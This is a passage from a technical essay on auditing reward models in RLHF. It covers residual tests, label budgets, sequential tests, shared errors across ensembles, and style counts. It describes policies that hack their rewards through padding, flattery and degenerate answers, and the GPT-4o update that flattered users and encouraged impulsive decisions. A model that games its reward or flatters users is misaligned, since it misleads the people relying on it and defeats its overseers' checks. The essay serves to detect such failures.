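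*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures both kinds of error before training begins. One of its verifiers could not detect padding, so it scored texts that cited everything above precise ones and was wrong on 20.8% of test pairs. When a policy was trained against it, the verifier's reward became nearly perfect while the true reward diverged from it. That error rate would look respectable for a reward model, but the errors all favoured padding, which the policy could easily produce more of. Pairwise accuracy can't show this. As *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out, it counts every wrong ordering as equally harmful, although some are harmless or even helpful in training.

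Over-scoring is harder to measure than accuracy because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. One solution is to pair each current response with an earlier checkpoint's response to the same prompt, and compare the reward model's predicted win rate with the observed one:

$$\text{over-scoring} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{\text{new}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{old}})\big) \;-\; \text{observed win rate}$$

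If the reward model predicts that the new policy wins 78% of 400 comparisons and people choose it in 60%, the gap is 18 points, with an interval of about ±5 points. Bai and colleagues' method of converting a rise in score into a predicted win rate assumes that this gap is zero. Because the gap comes from comparing two checkpoints, it doesn't reveal errors that affect both equally.

The observed win rate measures the policy and by itself provides little information about the reward model. A policy that improved for most of a round and then got worse can still beat the checkpoint it started from. Comparing it with a checkpoint from the middle of the round would reveal the decline.

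### The residual test

The audit in *Causal Judge Evaluation* puts scores and labels on a common scale. Landesberg and Narayan first fit a map $f$ from the cheap judge's score $S$ to the trusted label $Y$ on one policy's responses. They use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. A second version of the map also uses response length, because language-model judges often favour longer answers regardless of quality.

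For each new policy, they label a sample of $m$ responses and calculate the average error of the map, called the mean residual:

$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(Y_i - f(S_i)\big), \qquad t = \frac{\bar\varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. If the map still holds on average, $\bar\varepsilon$ is close to zero. A negative value means the judge now overrates the policy, and a $t$ beyond about ±2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Landesberg and Narayan tested four policies at once, so they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125.

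In the benchmark of five policies, the clone, the policy with a different system prompt and the larger model all passed. The deliberately unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second benchmark used programming problems, with unit tests as the trusted source. Two variants of the base model's prompt passed, and an unhelpful policy that deliberately wrote buggy code failed at −0.28.

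These were fixed policies, not successive rounds of RLHF, and none had been trained against the judge. An optimised policy should be harder to audit, because training favours the responses that the judge overrates and the resulting shift may begin small. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, a handful of labels would be enough to detect a shift of 0.31. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. Under the same assumption, 50 labels would detect a shift of about 0.08 four times in five, and 200 labels would detect a shift of about 0.04 at the same rate. Passing the test means only that any shift was probably smaller than the test could reliably detect.

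Optimisation also pushes scores beyond the range on which developers fitted the map. Isotonic regression is flat above the highest labelled score, so it predicts the same quality for every response that scores higher. Landesberg and Narayan suggest not reporting a policy's absolute quality if more than 5% of its scores fall outside the range and the curve is flat there. This could easily happen in every round of RLHF. Developers can fix it by labelling responses from the new part of the range and refitting the map.

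Errors can also cancel to give a mean residual of zero. If the judge overrates the top-scoring tenth of responses by 0.18 and underrates the rest by 0.02, the average error is zero, but the policy will move towards the overrated tenth. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the mean residual within each tenth of the responses. With 200 labels, each tenth has only 20, enough to detect a shift of about 0.13 under the same assumption.

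When a policy fails, developers can refit the map on labels from that policy. They can also add the mean residual to the estimate, but this corrects only the average.

### Where calibration survived training and where it didn't

The mathematics run in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* was an unusually complete audit because all 25,600 training samples per run were checked against an answer key. The researchers calibrated the judge, a model with about 27 billion parameters, on 1,024 answers from four other models and then froze it.

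On the policy's own changing answers, the judge's expected calibration error was 0.074. This measure sorts answers into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between the prediction and the share that were correct. A second judge, which used the same underlying model but took the probability directly from its next-token predictions, had an error of 0.141. When only one of eight answers to a problem was correct, the first judge ranked it highest 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The change in the policy therefore did little harm in this run.

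A second experiment trained the policy only on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong. The judge's average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge therefore overrated the policy by 11 points, after underrating it by 4 to 6 in the first run. The harder problems probably caused this change, not the training, because the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout. An audit on the original mixture of problems would have missed this error.

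The researchers propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. They haven't tried this in training, but in a separate test on programming problems, recalibrating on 100 labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Each training result comes from one random seed, and the judge was about 15 times as large as the policy.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports the opposite outcome with a much simpler reward model, a linear model of surface features of program code, fitted once to 1,600 samples that the researchers had executed. During training, the model's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The true reward, measured by running the code, peaked at 0.62 and then collapsed to 0.06 as the policy settled on degenerate answers of about 17 tokens. The policy was only 1.35 nats from its starting point, yet auditing even a few samples at the end would have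 revealed a gap of more than half the scale. The distance a policy has moved is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs auditing.

A reward model can also fail on a policy that hasn't been through RLHF at all. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a preference model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models. On pairs from their own fine-tuned model, it agreed with human labellers only 56% of the time. They then separated the test pairs by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter response. These are averages over their ten types of task:

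| Source of the test pairs | Accuracy when the longer response was better | Accuracy when the shorter response was better |
|---|---|---|
| Other models, as in training | 80% | 67% |
| Their own model | 66% | 46% |

The preference model had learned something besides length about other models' responses, but little of it carried over to their own model. Two responses from the same model are probably closer in quality than responses from different models, which would lower accuracy in both columns. But harder comparisons push accuracy towards 50%, not below it, so the 46% suggests that the preference model was relying on length. Razin and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem, where a reward model trained only on other models' responses was 59% accurate on the policy's responses.

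### How many labels an audit needs

The number of labels depends mainly on the smallest fall in accuracy that would matter. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level:

| Fall in accuracy | Pairs, if the old accuracy is known exactly | Pairs in each sample, if both accuracies are estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 65% | 160 | 330 |
| 75% to 70% | 610 | 1,250 |
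| 75% to 72% | 1,700 | 3,400 |

An audit of a few hundred pairs can therefore detect a collapse like the ones in Nie and colleagues' table, but not a loss of two or three points. Lower accuracy on fresh pairs may also mean that the comparisons have become harder. Having a second person label some of the pairs gives a rough idea of how much agreement is possible.

Rare failures need far more labels. If 0.1% of responses contain a serious failure, the chance that an audit of 500 responses includes at least one is

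$$1 - 0.999^{500} = 39\%$$

An audit needs about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure of a kind that occurs in 0.1% of responses. If an audit finds no failures in 500 responses, it shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. For a service that gives a million responses a day, even a rate of 0.1% means a thousand failures a day. If the reward model overrates these failures, further optimisation will make them more common.

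A cheap judge can reduce the number of human labels an audit needs. The judge scores every fresh response, and the auditor uses human labels on a random subset to correct the judge's average error. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) cites a result that this kind of correction saves at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

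### Oversampling the highest scores

Random sampling wastes labels on ordinary responses. Exploits of a reward model get high scores by definition, so developers can generate many responses, score them all, and label a larger share of the top scorers. They then undo the imbalance with weights. If response $i$ had a known probability $q_i$ of being labelled, and $e_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate among all $N$ responses is

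$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \frac{e_i}{q_i}$$

These weights are much safer than the importance weights for old data because the developers choose the $q_i$ and can keep them from becoming too small.

Suppose a developer generates 20,000 responses, of which 20 are exploits, and all 20 are among the 200 highest scores. The developer labels a random 100 of those 200 and a random 400 of the other 19,800. The 100 high-scoring responses should include about ten exploits, and the chance of missing all 20 is negligible. After weighting to correct for the oversampling of high scores, the estimated failure rate should be about 0.1%, which is the true rate. A simple random sample of 500 would miss every exploit about 60% of the time.

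The advantage disappears if the failures don't score highly. If the 20 failures all lie outside the top 200, the 400 remaining labels have only a 33% chance of including one. Oversampling is also unnecessary once an exploit has spread to most of the policy's output, since any sample will then contain it.

Many methods instead concentrate labels where the judge is least certain. The standard version, Neyman allocation, gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of labels if the judge's uncertainty is realistic. Zhou and colleagues show how Neyman allocation can backfire when developers compare two versions of a model. They score each prompt 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, so developers label that prompt at a twentieth of the normal rate. If only the old version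 is right, the correction is about −2, and dividing it by 0.05 to account for the lower labelling rate gives −40 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1.

A sequential test has to allow for such a value even if it never occurs, so evidence accumulates more slowly. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, replacing a judge that was 93.3% accurate with one that was 99.9% accurate made Neyman allocation need more labels. Their method labels every prompt at a rate at least proportional to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction. This matters for reward models because exploits are often confident mistakes, which sampling by uncertainty would rarely select.

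### Dividing labels between calibration and audit

The residual test uses some labels to fit the map from scores to quality and others to check whether the map still holds. The same labels can't do both, because isotonic regression makes the residuals average exactly zero on the data it was fitted to. A developer who refits the map on the new policy's labels and then tests it on those same labels will always pass.

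The precision of the test depends on both sets. If the map's average error comes only from its limited number of labels, the standard error of the mean residual is roughly

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_{\text{fit}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{audit}}}}$$

With 400 labels and $s = 0.2$, the smallest detectable shift is about 0.056 if the labels are split evenly between fitting the map and auditing it, and about 0.085 if 350 are used for fitting and 50 for the audit. An even split is best if both sets have to be new. In later rounds, the developer already has the labels used to fit the map, so all the new ones can go to the audit. If the audit fails, the developer can fit a new map to the audit labels, but needs another sample to check it.

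A related decision is how many responses to score cheaply for each trusted label. Landesberg and Narayan derive the split that gives the most precise estimate of a policy's quality for a fixed budget. If a cheap score costs $c_S$ and a trusted label costs $c_Y$, the best ratio of $m$ labels to $n$ scores is

$$\frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c_S}{c_Y}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}}$$

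The variances $\sigma^2_{\text{cal}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}$ describe the uncertainty from fitting the map and from the choice of prompts, respectively. At the optimum, calibration's share of the total variance equals the labels' share of the budget. In the paper's benchmark, a trusted label cost about 16 times as much as a cheap score. With 1,000 scores and 50 labels, calibration caused about 90% of the variance, but labels took only about 44% of the spending. For 1,000 scores, the formula gives an optimum of about 170 labels. If a human label cost 1,000 times as much as a score, the optimum would be only about 21.

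They also found that a fixed number of labels is better spread over a larger set of scored prompts than used to label a small set more completely.

### Auditing in every round

Repeated audits produce false alarms. If a reward model never gets worse and a team audits it 20 times at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Checking after every new label is worse still. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) reran an ordinary test on a rolling window after each observation, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs even though nothing in the data had changed.

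Testing by betting avoids this, and both Li and Zhou and colleagues use it. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. To test whether accuracy is still at least 75%, a developer could multiply the wealth by 1.375 whenever the reward model disagrees with the labeller and by 0.875 whenever it agrees. At exactly 75% accuracy, the average factor is

$$0.25 \times 1.375 + 0.75 \times 0.875 = 1$$

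so the bets are fair and no strategy makes the wealth grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the developer looks. If accuracy has fallen to 65%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 120 labels on average. If it has fallen only to 72%, these bets are too large and the wealth tends to shrink, so smaller bets are needed. Zhou and colleagues average over many bet sizes to avoid having to choose one.

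A developer can reset the wealth to 1 at the start of each round, but must then raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 200 to keep the chance of any false alarm over ten rounds below 5%. Carrying the wealth over between rounds avoids the higher threshold, but a long period of good results would use up the wealth and delay detection of a later fall.

Audits also need to report results separately for each kind of prompt. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell on only one topic, in a way the cheap judge could not detect. Testing the pooled data never revealed the drop, even with trusted labels on 30% of the responses, but testing each topic separately did.

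If the trusted source is a language model judge, its provider may change the model between rounds. Li detects this with an anchor set of human-labelled items, which the judge rescores throughout the audit. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. It did so in 110 of 120 runs after a change to a stricter scoring prompt.

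### Errors that labellers share with the reward model

All these methods measure agreement with the trusted source. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality $r^*$ plus an error $b$ that it learned from its labellers and an error $e$ of its own. If the auditors have the same bias $b$ and some random noise $\eta$, the difference between score and label is

$$(r^* + b + e) - (r^* + b + \eta) = e - \eta$$

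An audit can't detect errors that its labellers share with the reward model, however many labels it collects. In the flattery example, an audit would have found 55% accuracy only because the labellers weren't swayed by the flattery. If they had rated it as highly as the reward model did, the measured accuracy could have been 80%. The risk is high in RLHF because the same vendor often supplies the labels for training and auditing, and optimisation favours whatever impresses those labellers.

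Language-model judges can have the same problem. In Landesberg and Narayan's programming benchmark, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065 on average. Preference for its own style could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that a model may fail to detect the kinds of mistakes it makes. The audit found the error only because unit tests supplied the trusted labels.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* shows how imperfect labels can reduce the benefit of refitting a reward model. When the researchers kept refitting the reward model on newly executed code, the policy ended with a true reward of 0.40, compared with 0.06 for the frozen reward model. With labels from a judge instead, it ended 0.11 lower, and the gap between score and true reward was about twice as large. Fresh labels were still much better than none, but the judge's labels were wrong by 0.32 on average, so an audit with that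 judge would have measured agreement with inaccurate labels rather than with the true reward.

Agreement is also weak evidence where the guidelines don't settle the answer. Razeghi cites evidence that a substantial part of preference data involves principles that conflict or don't apply. Labellers then rely on unwritten habits, and a reward model trained on their choices learns those habits.

The best protection is a trusted source with information that the original labellers lacked, such as a reference answer, the result of running the code, or an expert with an hour to check the claims. Such labels are expensive, but developers need them for only part of the audit. If experts relabel a random 200 of the responses that ordinary labellers have already judged, the average difference between the two sets of labels estimates the shared error, to the extent that the experts are free of it.

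## Independent reward models and live tests as warning signs

An on-policy audit requires new labels for every checkpoint it covers, so few teams can run one throughout training. Between audits, developers can look for warning signs without collecting new preference labels. They can score the policy's outputs with a second reward model, measure disagreement within an ensemble, track KL distance, count stylistic habits, or test the policy on a small share of users.

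### A reward model kept for testing

Bai and colleagues tried the second reward model in 2022 by splitting their comparisons in half and training separate reward models on each half. The *train* models supplied the reward for RLHF, and the *test* models only scored the resulting policies. Both kinds came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained every policy against the largest train model in one set of runs, and against a train model of the policy's own size in the other.

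Scores from two reward models don't share a zero point, so the researchers first subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. The train and test models' scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave the policy a higher average score than the test model did. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored badly under the largest test model.

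The test model's score should lag behind the train model's even while quality is still improving, because optimisation favours responses that the train model happens to overrate, and the test model won't overrate all the same ones. A test score that stops rising, or falls, is a more serious sign than a gap between the two.

Splitting the data also makes each reward model less accurate, because it learns from only half the comparisons. By the formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness comparisons, accuracy falls by roughly one percentage point. A team could retrain on all the comparisons afterwards, but it would then be using a reward model that the test had not covered.

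In a later check, crowdworkers compared snapshots of a policy from different stages of training. The reward model's scores on held-out prompts had predicted a much larger improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the overestimate arose because other models had written the earlier replies in the held-out conversations, while the crowdworkers talked to the snapshots themselves. A second reward model that scores the same responses to the same prompts can't reveal this problem.

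Bai and colleagues called the split experiments inconclusive because the train and test models might share the same faults.

### Errors that related models share

Comparing scores from two reward models cannot reveal an error that both models share. If both overrate flattery because the same labellers did, both scores will rise as flattering answers spread. An audit has the same limitation when its labellers share the reward model's bias.

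Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no calculation on the scores alone can identify an error common to all the models, however many models the ensemble has. If a response's true quality were higher by any amount and the shared error lower by the same amount, every score would stay the same. Only information from outside the ensemble can separate the two cases.

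Reward models can share errors because they were fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The 25 resulting reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. But when one of them picked the best of several responses, models that shared its pretraining seed scored its picks higher than models with a different seed did. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore suspect that the earlier split experiment understated the problem, since its train and test models had the same pretraining data.

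Sharing preference data has a similar effect. The same study evaluated the finished policies with a large reward model trained on the same comparisons and with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on them. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more cases in which further optimisation made the policy worse.

The choice of base model also affects how independent two reward models are. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They cite two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Two reward models built on Gemma would probably agree about "Love", but their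 agreement would be weak evidence of what people prefer.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer of 100 people served as the truth. The average correlation $\rho$ between two models' errors was 0.39, and the number of independent judges that $n$ such models are worth is

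$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

By this measure, the nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.6. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of the 29 answers may be defensible, because Kohli drew the questions from a dataset built to study human disagreement. But on preference pairs from RewardBench, the nine models were again equivalent to only about two independent judges.

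Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low because they used another learned model as the stand-in for true quality, and they show that any noise in the stand-in cannot be distinguished from an error that all the tested models share.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Disagreement between reward models is still useful for detecting errors they don't share. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 steps of RLHF and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining. Rising disagreement is therefore a sign that the policy has moved towards responses whose scores the preference data doesn't determine.

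Comparing rankings is safer than comparing raw scores, because two models can give different scores while ranking every response identically.

Low disagreement is harder to interpret. Suppose the shared error has variance $V_c$ across responses and each of $J$ models has an independent error with variance $V_u$. Then

$$\text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,V_u, \qquad \text{error variance of the mean score} = V_c + \frac{V_u}{J}$$

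Here disagreement is the variance of the models' scores for one response. Two ensembles of four models, each model with a total error variance of 1, could look like this:

| | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 90% of the error variance shared | 0.075 | 0.925 |

The second ensemble disagrees a tenth as much, but its mean score is far less reliable.

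Many teams also use the ensemble's mean as the reward, which reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-N tests on summaries, responses picked by an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the original policy's 90% of the time, against 85% for a single reward model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result as it grows, but notes that models with a common base may share mistakes that averaging can't remove. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different families scored a policy's answers to grade-school maths problems. The policy's accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

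Disagreement within an ensemble is a less reliable warning sign when the same ensemble supplies the reward. Some versions subtract a penalty when the models disagree, so training favours responses that all the models overrate by similar amounts, and disagreement stays low.

### Distance and stylistic habits

Measuring KL distance requires no labels or second reward model. For detecting staleness, the useful reference is the policy that produced the newest comparisons, not the original fine-tuned one. A large distance means that those comparisons may no longer describe current responses. The distance doesn't show whether the responses improved, and in the flattery example, serious damage occurred at only 0.74 nats.

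Bai and colleagues noticed that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, and hoped such regularities might help detect unexpected behaviour. But this pattern isn't reassuring, because if the original policy's scores are normally distributed, the exponential tilt described earlier makes the average score grow this way even if the scores have nothing to do with quality.

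Counts of stylistic habits are a more specific warning sign. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% with most of the single reward models and with the ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, so people had shown no general preference for them, yet every model in the ensemble rewarded them. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

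A simple script could have detected all these changes. With 500 responses from each policy, even a rise from 8% to 12% would be just large enough to distinguish from sampling error.

Nie and colleagues use such counts throughout their production runs. They compare how often a feature appears in preferred and rejected responses, then track it in the policy's output after each stage of training. The counts show that a habit is spreading but not why. In one experiment, they removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

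Alarms should cover both increases and decreases in a behaviour. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on maths answers that were either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised padding, so they more often preferred a wrong answer to a correct but wordy one. All five also scored direct wrong answers above wrong answers that admitted uncertainty. A policy trained against such models might stop expressing doubt, which a count of hedging phrases would show.

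But developers can count only the habits they have thought of, and an increase isn't always a fault. Users may well want more lists.

### Version 12 of Meta's chat model

Nie and colleagues describe in unusual detail how these signals looked before a release of their social chat model went wrong. They calculated how often the reward model preferred each new version's responses to the previous version's, separately for prompts from internal testers and from users.

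They also ran a seven-day A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get either the new model or the current one, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. These are the results for all eight versions since the public launch, with italics where the 95% interval includes zero:

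| Version | Win rate, internal prompts | Win rate, user prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | *−0.4%* | *+3.5%* |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | *+1.4%* |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | *+0.05%* | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
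| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | *+0.4%* | +5.0% |

On user prompts, version 12 looked like the best release so far. It also won 66.8% of comparisons under the team's pairwise preference model. But on internal prompts, the reward model scored the previous version higher. The live test found no gain in breadth and a 2.9% loss of depth (interval −5.6% to −0.2%). This was a failed update rather than a collapse, but it followed a version that had raised depth by 18%.

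Nie and colleagues concluded that optimisation had overfitted to user traffic and pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%.

The researchers' results only weakly support the 65% ceiling. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on user prompts and were among the most successful releases. The researchers write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but their table lists version 14 at 68.1%. Only version 12 would exceed a 70% ceiling, but that ceiling would be based on one failure.

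The difference between the win rates is more convincing, at 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. The internal win rate was also informative by itself, since the three versions with the lowest values were the three without a clear gain in breadth. Both patterns come from looking back over eight releases, so they may not hold for later ones.

It isn't entirely clear what the two win rates compare. The main text describes win rates on two kinds of traffic, which suggests one reward model and two sets of prompts, but a figure caption describes reward models trained on different traffic. If the main text is right, the divergence means the apparent gains didn't carry over to other prompts, whereas if the caption is right, the divergence is closer to the split between train and test models.

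The evidence from style is also mixed. Nie and colleagues write that emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12 and that they corrected it afterwards. But in their detailed results, emoji appeared in 16% of version 11's responses and 17% of version 12's, down from 20% of version 10's.

A reward model's win rate can be too high even when nothing has gone wrong. Before the launch, people also compared each of versions 2 to 7 with the version before it. They preferred the newer version 50% to 53% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 54% to 58% of the time. The results include no human comparisons for later versions, so they don't directly show how people would have judged version 12's responses.

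### When the live metric rewards the fault

An A/B test avoids some of the weaknesses of a second reward model, because real users react to the current policy in conversations it helped shape. But some users have to use a possibly faulty model before the test can reveal a problem, and the result is only as reliable as the metric.

Engagement depth can rise when users leave. Suppose half of the users send 2 messages a week and the other half send 20, so the average is 11. If a bad update drives away all the light users, depth rises to 20. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both. Neither measures whether the conversations were good for users, who may write more because the model flatters them or because it needs three attempts to answer a question.

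Explicit ratings have similar problems. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed closely with the preference reward model and trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, so they apparently gave no warning of the failure. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. The team decided not to use these predictions directly as an RL reward.

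OpenAI had used such ratings in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each check had found before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
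| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also used these ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rate agreeable answers highly, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the same ratings then make the change look like an improvement in testing. A larger A/B test would have made this wrong conclusion look more certain.

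The test's short horizon may have made this worse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer at first and regret following its advice a month later.

The experts had not explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their vague unease against good evaluations and a positive user test, and launched the model. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, considered the decision to launch the biggest mistake. The problem was clear after two days of wider use. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day.

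OpenAI has not published figures for the A/B test or the expert reviews, so outsiders can't tell how strong either signal was. One case also doesn't prove that experts' impressions are generally more reliable than live tests. The impressions were useful here because the experts judged the model against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy, while user ratings measured whether people liked the answers.

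OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early-testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback.
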